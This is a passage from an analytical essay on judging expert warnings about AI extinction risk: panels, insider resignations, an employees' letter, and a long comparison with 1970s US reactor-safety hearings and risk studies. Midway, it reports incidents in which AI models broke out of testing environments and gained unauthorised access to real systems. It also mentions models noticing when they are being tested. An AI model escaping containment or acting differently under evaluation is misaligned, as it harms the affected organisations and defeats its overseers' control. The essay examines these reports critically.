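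There are still good reasons for geographical balance. Governments are more likely to accept findings from a body that includes their own people, and members of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel are tasked with promoting its findings at home. Agreement within a balanced panel may also be better evidence, because researchers in Nairobi and Seoul are less likely to have copied one another than colleagues in the same laboratory.

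Some experts serve on more than one body. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and also sits on the EU panel. If the two bodies reach the same conclusion about a danger, their findings are not fully independent.

Governments help choose the experts in every case, and may prefer those who will tell them what they want to hear. The International AI Safety Report deals with this by keeping the nominees out of the writing. Bengio, the chair, explains that their advisory panel gives only technical feedback. But the UK government commissioned the chair, and the secretariat belongs to the UK's AI Security Institute, as IISD's *Expert report identifies AI risks, recommends solutions* notes. A sceptic could add that Bengio has publicly warned of catastrophic risks from AI. The safeguard against a chair's bias is procedural. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) says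 that the report should explain where and why experts disagree, and that it can record dissenting views if contributors cannot reach consensus.

Two of the bodies also limit their experts' role. The International AI Safety Report endorses no policy, and the UN panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". Both therefore cover only what AI systems do, what they may become able to do and what harm they might cause, and leave governments to choose policies and decide which risks are acceptable. The EU panel works closer to policy because it advises on enforcing an existing law.

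### Testing an opinion and testing a person

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified and then assessed each of his opinions separately, whereas the panels' entry rules cover only the person. Someone the Commission appointed for her knowledge of computing power can vote on an alert about biological weapons, and her vote counts as much as a biologist's. An alert needs a majority of the panel, at least 31 of the 60 members, and on almost any subject most of those members will be relying on colleagues who know it better.

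A judge would ask what basis the computing specialist had for her view of biological weapons. But judges usually examine an expert's reasoning because the other side has objected to it, so a mistaken assumption that suits both sides may go unchallenged. Panel members work together for years and come from different fields, so each can check her answers with colleagues who know what she does not, as Ballantyne advises. A panel can also report that a danger is plausible, that nobody can put a reliable number on it, and that some members disagree, whereas Gonzalez Rogers could only admit or exclude an opinion.

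The EU panel's work includes the subject that she kept from the jury. On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of AI models, and on whether AI systems might come to improve themselves. The panel's job includes finding out how serious such dangers are, so nobody had to show first that extinction was probable.

A reader who comes across an expert in the news can use both tests. The panels' criteria, such as relevant research and independence from AI companies, help the reader decide whom to listen to. The reader can then ask, as the judge did, whether the expert worked out each claim or is repeating it.

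## Warnings from people who work at AI companies

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and gave his reasons on the social network X. He had spent three years at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI, and he accused both of "gambling with our lives". According to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

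Lichtenberg (2026) pointed out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior and better credentialed people had made much the same argument as Coxon at least four times since 2023. But Coxon had worked at AI companies, and many people seem to have taken that as a reason to believe him.

### Coxon's resignation

Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he studied mathematics at Cambridge, traded commodities, and joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers who had not worked in AI. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, images and code. He never worked on safety. According to Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One*, he moved to Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and he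 left after four months.

Coxon criticised OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* quotes his view that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic had, but thought they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. He called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition but, as Stanciuc (2026) stressed in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. His most quoted claim was that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by the end of the decade.

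Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. (Alignment means making an AI system's behaviour match human intentions.) He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Both men were talking about future systems. Coxon told CNN that current models might damage infrastructure but were not intelligent enough to cause extinction.

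The BBC then asked Geoffrey Hinton about Hubinger's figure. He called it not unreasonable but said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk. NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* reports that he also thought it very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent. These statements are hard to reconcile, because a person who cannot estimate a risk has little basis for ruling out 1 percent.

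Hinton later told the *Guardian*, in October, that he was not predicting anything, according to DoNews' *辛顿回怼黄仁勋*. He uses a number to convey that the danger is serious, since nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning. His number therefore does not corroborate Hubinger's. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had complained that Hinton's number had no basis in science or research, and that a scientist saying it did not make it scientific. Huang has a point about the number, although he sells chips to AI companies and would lose money if they slowed down.

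Politicians reacted within days. Senator Bernie Sanders said that the people building the technology admitted it could threaten humanity's future. Later that month he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development. Hinton addressed a briefing for senators on 16 September, shown in a photograph accompanying *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. President Trump said the only guardrail the country needed was a "strong and smart" president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

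Forlini (2026), a reporter on AI, objected that Coxon had not said what anyone should do. Coxon did suggest costly measures in interviews, such as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. But he learned little in three years of pretraining research about how governments could enforce such a ban, or how it would affect countries that obeyed it. Sanders had a better reason to cite Coxon on what AI researchers fear than on whether Sanders's bill would work.

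### The employees' letter and Wang's statement

Six weeks before he resigned, Coxon had signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter only for employees of the companies that develop the most advanced AI, rather than for celebrities or the general public. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted governments to be able to slow AI down later, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

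On 28 July, the day the letter came out, akrolsmir, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, saved a copy of the list of signatories as *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Of the 1,134 signatories in that copy, 867 gave their names and 267 were anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The programmer Simon Willison later gave the total number of signatories as 1,324.

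Google and Meta are far larger than Anthropic, and a much smaller share of their staff signed. The list cannot show whether this is because Anthropic's staff know something that Google's do not, or because Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the safety-minded company, attracts people who already worry about AI.

Signing also took less courage than leaving. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An employee who signs the same statement as the boss risks little and may partly be following the boss. By Goldman's rule about people who copy one another, a thousand such signatures are much weaker evidence than a thousand separate judgements. The signatories also include a recruiter,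 a salesman and a content producer, who are presumably non-specialists.

The letter is good evidence that senior people at competing companies wanted a way to slow down together. The technical staff among them can help judge whether outsiders could detect a large training run, but they have no special knowledge of whether rival governments would agree to limit one.

On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gave a similar warning. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him as writing that superintelligence "is arriving" and that he found it hard to imagine humans keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits. He denied that superintelligence was inevitable and said the industry would probably have to leave its "default path".

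Wang's main evidence came from a competitor, Anthropic. Two days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician there, had announced that he and the company's Claude model had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture closely connected with prime numbers. The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* cites a *Scientific American* report that independent mathematicians considered the proof almost certainly valid. Wang argued that AI research is much less demanding than that proof, so models will soon automate the research and improve themselves.

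Anyone could have made this argument from the news, but it is incomplete. Mathematicians can check a proof line by line, while AI researchers must also choose which experiments are worth running and often wait for ambiguous results. A model that excels at mathematics may therefore still need people for AI research. Wang acknowledged gaps in know-how and experimentation but did not show that they would close soon.

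### Inside facts and forecasts

An insider's warning may deserve more weight than an outsider's because the insider can see facts that the company keeps private. The insider may also have relevant skill, or may be speaking against their own interests, which people seldom do unless they believe what they are saying. Each reason supports only some claims. Access, for example, supports only those that depend on having been inside the company.

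| Claim | Who made it | Kind of claim | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives express more fear in private than to the press | Coxon | Inside report | Ask other staff |
| Colleagues call the next year or two "crunch time" | Coxon | Inside report | Ask other staff |
| Models notice when people are testing them | Coxon | Inside report | Let independent testers study the models |
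| Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence | Hubinger | Inside report | Ask Anthropic to publish one |
| Leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research | "Pacing the Frontier" | Inside report | Compare with the companies' later results |
| AI could be out of control by the end of 2027 | Coxon | Forecast | Wait |
| AI has a more than 10 percent chance of killing everyone within a decade | Hubinger | Forecast | No good test |
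| Humans would struggle to control AI that improves itself without limits | Wang | Forecast | No safe test |

Coxon's most quoted sentence is an insider's account of what his colleagues believe about the danger. Hubinger's confirmation makes it credible that at least some of them hold those beliefs. This is useful because surveys of published AI researchers probably miss many people at the leading companies, but it does not show whether the colleagues are right.

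Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower" because he revealed no company secrets. In an interview for Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners. His accusation that the company was acting irresponsibly was therefore a judgement about joining the race at all, which people who never worked at Anthropic can also make.

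Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, made a stronger but vague claim about conduct when he left earlier. He wrote that employees "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most", as Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* reports. He was describing something he saw, but without an example of a test that managers skipped or a result they ignored, people outside the company can do little with the claim.

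Hubinger's admission about the missing plan is the most informative item in the table, because he heads the work and would probably know if a plan existed. His position lends less support to his 10 percent figure, since Anthropic has no data on how often superintelligences kill their makers.

### What skill adds

Coxon has contributory expertise in AI through his work on pretraining. Pretraining largely determines what a model can do, so he is well placed to say how quickly new models are improving. Other staff train the finished model to behave in particular ways. A former colleague, Will DePue, told Hindustan Times that Coxon was "building the brain" and that someone else taught it how to act. Hubinger's experience is more relevant to whether such training will keep working as models grow more capable. Coxon has also said that models advanced in mathematics much faster than he expected.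 This is a reason to treat his new, shorter forecasts as a correction of an earlier mistake, but also to doubt that he can date the next change precisely.

Hubinger studies how AI systems could go wrong, so Yampolskiy's complaint about asking the wrong experts doesn't apply to him. Sceptics can still reply that worried people choose that work.

Hinton is more distinguished technically than either of them, but he left Google in 2023 and speaks from outside the companies. Much of his case does not depend on inside access. He argues that an AI system pursuing whatever goal people give it may adopt intermediate goals that give it a reason to get rid of people, even if no one involved is malicious. Readers can examine that argument without trusting Hinton, and specialists can test parts of it on existing models.

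Wang is harder to assess. He co-founded Scale AI, which labels training data, and now directs a large research laboratory at Meta. He must hear a good deal about what Meta's unreleased models can do, and a report on that would have been useful. Instead he made a general argument, and the next day he wrote that leaders of other laboratories had already said much of it.

In Common Dreams, a progressive news site, Representative Yassamin Ansari used Wang's statement to ask how many more engineers and scientists had to warn about catastrophe before Congress regulated the AI industry. But his warning added little to earlier ones, because he repeated their arguments and relied on public events. An engineer who described an unpublished test result might have added more.

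### Whether warnings are marketing

Sceptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products look powerful, and therefore useful to businesses. Coxon insisted that the fears were not a "marketing stunt", but someone running one would also deny it. What he and others gave up is better evidence that they were sincere.

Jacob Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested (become his to keep), and he said he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He still holds shares in OpenAI. He did gain in other ways. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* notes that he had a Wikipedia article within a day and would have more career choices, possibly including work as an independent commentator. He also gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting, and AI safety groups quickly spread his words.

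Some supporters of faster AI development concluded that Coxon's resignation was part of a plot to win regulation that would favour the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and then asked for advice. Three nuclear engineers also resigned publicly in the 1970s to warn about their industry, and people who want public attention usually plan how to get it. His preparations are therefore weak evidence of a plot, and they have no bearing on whether AI is dangerous.

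Money can also keep staff quiet, so the silence of an employee with valuable shares is poor evidence that he or she sees no danger. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), six of them anonymously, according to The Hill. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with shares or other benefits they had already earned. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were not yet regulated.

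Those shares may soon be easier to sell. The Associated Press reported in September that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic has also considered how its staff would sell shares after a listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Unusual Plan for Employee Stock Sales After It Goes Public*. Talk of awesome and frightening technology might raise the share price, but a law that stopped companies from training better models would almost certainly lower it.

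Readers can separate warnings that could be advertising from those that would make poor advertising by asking what the speaker wants done or admits. Coxon's suggested ban would probably lower the value of his OpenAI shares. Hubinger's 10 percent figure could suit a company that markets itself as responsible, but his admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence could not. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for tools that would also bind competitors, so it threatened each company less than a demand to stop alone would have.

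Wang's statement does worst on this test. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes a follow-up post in which he said he was proud of the work he and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had done on safety. Will Fithian, a statistics professor at Berkeley who agreed with the thrust of the warning, noticed that Wang never said Meta would slow down or that governments should make it do so. Wang did mention that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, which is a real sacrifice if safety was the reason, but he presented the delay as a credit to the company.

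When someone sacrifices a great deal to give a warning, it shows only that they believe it. Many people have given up careers for beliefs that turned out to be false. Evidence that AI systems are already hard to control has to come from elsewhere, and in 2026 the companies provided some of it.

That summer, about a week apart, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added safeguards. Outsiders could check these reports, which they cannot do with an employee's feeling of dread. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and was one of the victims, could compare OpenAI's account with its own records. Announcing such an incident may advertise a model's power, but it also invites lawsuits and regulation.

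The incidents support Coxon's claim that companies are struggling to contain the systems they already have, but they don't support any particular probability of extinction. An opinion article in ITWeb, a South African technology publication, argues that they also do not prove that the systems are superintelligent, and that an apparent loss of control may only be the result of careless security. People gave the agents their permissions and decided how closely to watch them. That is a fair criticism of the phrase "gone rogue", but careless security at the leading companies is still worrying if their models keep getting better at hacking.

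### The objection to treating builders as authorities

An October 2026 essay in the British magazine Prospect criticises how the news media handled Coxon and Hubinger. It argues that journalists barely questioned where the claims came from because they assumed that people who make a technology must know best what it will do to the world. One television presenter said only "Wow" when Hinton endorsed the 10 percent figure on air.

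The linguist Emily Bender, of the University of Washington, complains in the essay about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Reporters listen eagerly to people in the industry, whether they promise wonders or predict doom, and put critics from elsewhere in a "sceptics box" or ignore them. According to the essay, enthusiasts and doomers are less different than they seem, since both proclaim how powerful the technology is. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that regulation built around a "future fantasy" would leave present harms and the companies' current power untouched. Those harms include job losses, disinformation, the theft of creative work and data centres' energy use.

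The essay also accuses AI researchers of making judgements outside their field. It says that since the 1950s they have held a view of the human mind that conflicts sharply with the views of people who study minds. For example, Hinton suspects that today's AI systems are conscious, but very few cognitive scientists agree.

Much of this is right. Coxon's career did not make him an authority on employment, democracy or law, and an editor who wanted to know how AI was affecting workplaces should have consulted someone else. Fithian, who takes the danger of superintelligence seriously, also wants public debate to "stop taking its cues from the AI industry".

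The objection is weaker as a reason to dismiss the warnings. Two groups can both call a technology powerful because it really is, and a claim that helps sales may still be true. Just as a chess program can take a queen without being conscious, Hinton's argument about intermediate goals does not depend on AI being conscious.

Calling superintelligence a fantasy is a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. Linguistics and science policy provide only part of the knowledge needed to make that forecast, and the people who expected slow progress did badly in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Chanda Prescod-Weinstein, a physicist quoted by Common Dreams, went further and said there was no risk of superintelligence coming. Her view on that question should be discounted as much as that of Stephen Hawking, who was also a physicist.

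Whether Stilgoe's worry about neglecting present harms applies depends partly on which rules a government chooses. A ban on superintelligence might do nothing for a worker who has lost a job to today's software. The ITWeb article recommends independent testing and compulsory incident reports as a response to ordinary failures, and these would also help outsiders check what people like Coxon say about the most advanced models. Coxon told *Wired* that if the worst does not happen, he might go to work for an auditing or transparency agency.

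## Reactor safety in the United States, 1971 to 1979

Unlike Coxon and Hubinger, who helped to build the technology they warned about, the best-known critics of American nuclear power in the early 1970s had never built a reactor. The federal Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both promoted and regulated reactors, and it employed or funded most of the people who understood reactor safety. Outsiders who challenged it could expect to be told that they were not experts.

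People who write about AI draw opposite lessons from the dispute over nuclear reactors. Some emphasise that outsiders exposed real weaknesses in reactor safety, and others that public opposition helped to restrict a comparatively safe source of energy.

### The hearings on emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system must refill the core with water within about a minute, or the fuel may melt. In late 1970 engineers in Idaho tested a small model of such a system. Steam swept the emergency water out through the broken pipe, a result the designers' computer programs had not predicted. The model was too crude to show that a real system would fail, but the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) relied on similar programs to judge real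 reactors.

The AEC tried to keep the test results quiet, even from the congressional committee that oversaw it, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's official history, *The Nuclear Power Debate, 1963–1975*. In June 1971 the AEC issued interim safety criteria so that licensing could continue. A month later the Union of Concerned Scientists, founded at MIT in 1969, publicised the failed tests.

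The group's leading critics of reactor safety were Henry Kendall, a particle physicist at MIT who later shared a Nobel Prize, and Daniel Ford, who was in his twenties and had a bachelor's degree in economics. Primack and von Hippel's sympathetic account, *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1974), reports that Kendall was at first unsure of the basic differences between the two main types of commercial reactor. But he and Ford did not have to know everything the AEC knew, because its case rested on a series of assumptions and they needed to find only one that was wrong.

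They soon found one. The AEC's calculations assumed that the core would keep its shape after losing its water. AEC-funded experiments at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee had shown fuel rods swelling and bursting hundreds of degrees below the peak temperature that the criteria allowed. The AEC had cancelled the experiments soon after these results began to appear.

When Kendall, Ford and a colleague visited Oak Ridge in November 1971, they were surprised to find that its safety researchers shared many of their doubts. Donald Trauger, a senior manager there, reported to the AEC that Kendall had properly used the laboratory's data to estimate how many swollen fuel rods might block the flow of cooling water. Goldman would count this as a third-party appraisal, and it was unusually strong because Trauger's laboratory depended on the AEC, which Kendall was criticising.

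In January 1972 the AEC opened national hearings on its criteria. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, four reactor manufacturers, a consortium of eighteen utility companies and a coalition of sixty citizens' groups, which the Union of Concerned Scientists advised. AEC employees sat as the hearing board. The hearings took 135 days over a year and a half, and the transcript filled more than 22,000 pages.

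Industry lawyers and the board objected when the citizens' groups chose Ford to question witnesses. He admitted he had never studied physics at college but said he could ask the right questions. One board member called him an "instant expert". The board let him take part provisionally because the groups said they had nobody better available.

Ford's most important witness was Milton Shaw, who ran the AEC's reactor development and most of its safety research. Shaw had said he wrote his testimony himself and that the criteria were adequate. Ford asked whether a formula in the criteria described steady or changing conditions, and Shaw could not remember ever considering it in those terms. When asked which documents he had consulted, he said he had been in the business for more than twenty years and could not recall them.

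Cross-examination partly tests memory, and a good engineer may forget where a formula came from. But Shaw was asking the board to accept his judgement because of his experience, and he could not connect that experience to his particular claims. Ford knew much less about reactors, but he had read the relevant documents recently. He had acquired what Collins and Evans call interactional expertise, which was enough for questioning witnesses.

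The AEC's own specialists damaged its case more than Ford or Kendall could have alone. Norman Lauben, who had served on the task force that developed the criteria, testified that he could not support them. If one variable in the calculations was 20 percent lower, which was within measurement uncertainty, a cooling system that met the criteria might fail to prevent a meltdown. Stephen Hanauer, the task force's chairman, disagreed. But when the citizens' lawyer, Myron Cherry, asked him which of the two men understood that subject better, Hanauer said Lauben did.

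An Oak Ridge metallurgist named Rittenhouse went further and read out the names of 28 colleagues who he said shared his concerns. Until then, newspaper readers would have thought that the government's experts agreed. This apparent agreement was poor evidence because the AEC had discouraged dissent. One of its lawyers accidentally gave Ford a document of advice to witnesses, which included never disagreeing with established policy. By Goldman's rule, the testimony of witnesses who follow such advice adds no evidence for the policy they defend.

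In August 1972 the industry questioned Kendall for nearly two weeks, and he held his ground. A lawyer for the manufacturer Westinghouse promised to test him on 24 technical disciplines but gave up after two. The same lawyer asked sarcastically whether anybody knew more than Kendall and Ford about any part of emergency cooling. Ford said that they would readily defer to the engineers who had spent their careers on it. Kendall said the trouble with Oak Ridge's engineers was "that they are not heard", not that they lacked knowledge.

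That claim was modest for an outsider, and the record supports it. The two men also claimed that the AEC had no basis for licensing water-cooled reactors at all, but they had less support from specialists for this larger claim. According to the official history, scientists at the national laboratories shared some of the group's reservations but did not endorse its alarmist language. One AEC dissenter wanted reactors to run at reduced power until more experiments were done. In December 1973 the AEC made small but important changes to the criteria and continued licensing reactors.

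Anyone deciding whether to stop licensing reactors needed to know how the country would otherwise generate its electricity, what that would cost, and how it would affect people's health. Ford was working on a study of these costs and benefits when he first heard about the reactor tests. The board treated his training in economics as a reason to limit his testimony, although that training was more relevant to the licensing decision than Kendall's training in particle physics.

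### What experiments could settle

Alvin Weinberg, who coined the term "trans-scientific", directed Oak Ridge during the hearings. He wrote to the AEC's chairman that he distrusted elaborate calculations that nobody had checked with full-scale experiments. Yet in 1972 he also worried that the public had joined the argument too early. In *Science and Trans-Science* (Weinberg, 1972), he classed the performance of emergency cooling as a scientific question, which specialists could answer through experiment and mutual criticism. He feared that political pressure might force a bad decision before they had finished.

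Weinberg was right that experiments could help. In December 1978 engineers in Idaho deliberately drained the cooling water from a small working reactor for the first time. The emergency system kept the fuel cooler than computer programs had predicted. On this evidence, the systems were better than the critics had feared. But the AEC had licensed dozens of large reactors before anyone ran that test, so it was partly lucky that its confidence proved justified. The hearings had also made the specialists' doubts public, which weakens Weinberg's case for letting specialists settle the matter first.

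Other questions about reactors were trans-scientific. Weinberg's example was a reactor in which all the safety rods, which stop the chain reaction, fail just as the turbine shuts down. Physics could establish that a catastrophe would follow unless engineers had provided further protection, and all experts agreed on this. But experts with sound credentials disagreed about whether all the rods could ever fail at once.

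Engineers put the chance of a catastrophic accident at around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg noted that checking such a figure by observation would require building perhaps a thousand reactors and running them for ten thousand years. If the estimate were correct, those ten million reactor-years would produce one accident on average. Engineers can instead calculate the figure from the reliability of a reactor's parts, but nobody can prove that the calculation includes every way the reactor might fail.

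Weinberg thought a scientist's most important duty in such cases was to say where science ends. He complained that neither side had done so in a dispute over low-level radiation. John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, who worked at an AEC-funded laboratory, had claimed that there would be 17,000 extra cancer cases a year if everyone in the country received the permitted dose, a figure they later raised to 32,000. Like Coxon, they gained special credibility from being insiders, but most radiation specialists thought the danger was far smaller. Weinberg wrote that researchers would need about eight billion mice to directly detect a half-percent rise in mutations at such doses.

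He accepted that the public should take part in questions that science could not answer, and he thought its involvement had made American reactors safer. Soviet engineers, who faced no such involvement, had long built pressurised-water reactors without containment shells, the strong buildings that hold in radioactivity after an accident. They thought that accidents requiring such shells were not credible.

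In a letter to the journal *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, the physicist Harvey Brooks suggested refining the idea of trans-science by separating questions that science can never answer from those it cannot answer yet. Estimating the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe may involve both kinds. Researchers might learn how to tell whether a trained model is hiding its aims, for example, but no experiment can safely measure how often superintelligences escape human control.

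### How the Rasmussen report calculated the danger

The AEC still wanted a numerical estimate, so in 1972 it commissioned a study of severe accidents led by Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT. Hanauer supported the idea but wondered whether the AEC dared to try it before it knew how, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The final version came out in October 1975 as WASH-1400.

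No American commercial reactor had had a catastrophic accident, so Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of one from recorded failures of pumps, valves and switches. They drew an event tree, which starts with one fault and branches at each point where a safety system could work or fail. The chance of a complete path through the tree is the chance of the first fault multiplied by the chance of each later step, given the steps before it.

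| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| A large pipe breaks | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| Emergency cooling fails, if the pipe has broken | 1 in 100 |
| The containment fails, if the core has melted | 1 in 10 |
| All three happen | 1 in 10 million per year |

The analysts worked out many such paths and added them up. They used a second diagram, a fault tree, to find the chance that a safety system would fail. A fault tree traces a failure back to the parts that could cause it. Suppose the emergency cooling in the table has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each pump fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in a hundred.

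But a single event, such as a cable fire, may disable both pumps at once. If such events cause a fifth of each pump's failures, both pumps will fail about one time in 38. The whole path then becomes more than two and a half times as likely, although neither pump has become less reliable. In March 1975 a technician looking for air leaks with a lighted candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some electrical cables. The fire burned for more than seven hours and nearly disabled the safety equipment of one reactor.

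WASH-1400 estimated the chance of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year and calculated that most meltdowns would kill few people or none. The executive summary, which far more people read than the technical volumes, presented reactor accidents as a smaller risk than aeroplane crashes, dam failures and earthquakes. *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report* (Gruss, 1974) describes an earlier joint report in which Kendall's group and the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, said that a draft of WASH-1400 seriously underestimated the hazards.

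By then Congress had split the AEC in two. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over reactor regulation in January 1975, later asked a panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review WASH-1400. The panel's seven members included Herbert Kouts, a former head of the government's reactor safety research, and von Hippel, who had co-written the admiring account about Ford and Kendall. Their agreement was therefore more informative than a report from either side would have been.

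In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the study's method. They could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in them. Some of the data were inadequate, some of the statistical procedures were questionable, and nobody could properly measure the effect of failures that shared a cause.

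Such a range can easily be too narrow. Suppose each of the three figures in the table could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If the errors are independent, some will partly cancel, and a standard way of combining them gives a factor of about 6.7 for the final answer. If the analysts made the same kind of mistake each time, perhaps by assuming that crews maintain equipment better than they do, the errors multiply and the answer could be wrong by a factor of 27.

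Lewis later repeated the distinction on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said he had no reason to think Rasmussen had overstated or understated the risk, but he was sure the uncertainty was much larger than the report stated. The panel's finding only partly supported the critics. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary of the review notes that Rasmussen's team had ignored or evaded some of the critics' cogent comments. But Kendall's group had said the estimates were too low, and Lewis's panel did not find that. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which took the industry's side, argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high, but conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13.

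Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, describe a problem that affects every calculation of a rare disaster. An expert who calculates a probability is really giving the probability of the disaster if the expert's argument is sound. The full probability has a second part:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose an engineer calculates that the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that she has overlooked something important, in which case the yearly chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The second part of the formula is then 1 in a million, ten times her calculated figure. Further work on the reliability of pumps would hardly change the total. She would do better to show the analysis to someone likely to find a mistake in it, and that person may come from outside her profession.

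In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its full endorsement of the executive summary. According to a passage quoted by WISE International, an anti-nuclear network, the Commission also no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable.

### Petitions and resignations

While specialists argued about WASH-1400, both sides tried to show that scientists supported them. In January 1975 more than thirty prominent scientists, led by the physicist Hans Bethe and including several other Nobel laureates, said they saw no reasonable alternative to greater use of nuclear power. In August the Union of Concerned Scientists delivered a petition from about 2,300 scientists who wanted the government to build far fewer reactors.

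The second list was much longer and the first had more distinguished signatories, but neither settled the dispute. Nobody had drawn a sample, so the totals depended on whom the organisers approached. Bethe had studied accidents in an experimental type of reactor, but most signatories on both sides had no special knowledge of emergency cooling. Both statements also made claims about energy policy, such as whether coal or conservation could replace reactors, and a Nobel Prize in physics is weak evidence that someone can judge those claims.

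The critics gained better witnesses on 2 February 1976, when three General Electric engineers, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh, resigned and announced that they would campaign for a California ballot measure to restrict new reactors. TIME's *The San Jose Three* describes all three as experts in their fields. They had worked on control rooms, safety systems and the containment of radiation. Minor had believed that the industry built in more protection than it needed until the Browns Ferry fire shook his confidence.

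Their case resembled Coxon's in several ways. In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) called reactors and nuclear weapons "a serious danger to the future of all life on this planet". The three men belonged to the same personal-growth movement, and another member had helped plan the announcement. Some scientists suspected a political motive. General Electric said the men had never raised any broad concern with management. The consumer advocate Ralph Nader praised their moral courage in a newspaper column, *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*.

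Minor knew how control systems could fail, but his letter also discussed waste storage, uranium supplies and the spread of nuclear weapons, subjects on which he was close to a layperson. Despite the resignations, California's voters rejected the measure in June by about two to one.

Congress questioned the engineers, and a fourth who had just left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, at hearings in February and March. It also asked the Commission's independent safety advisers which of the men's points were new. Moeller (1976), in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony*, replied for the advisers that most were not, and listed six that were. One was the need to update the simulators used to train operators, which the Commission's staff had already dismissed as no problem. Another was standardising control rooms to reduce human error, which the advisers had not specifically considered.

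This was a better way to examine a warning than arguing about whether the men were sincere, because it divided a general claim of danger into particular faults, and specialists could say what they knew about each. Two of the faults soon looked more important than the specialists had thought.

### What Three Mile Island vindicated

On 28 March 1979 a pressure relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained out of the core. The control room instruments did not show clearly what was happening. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted.

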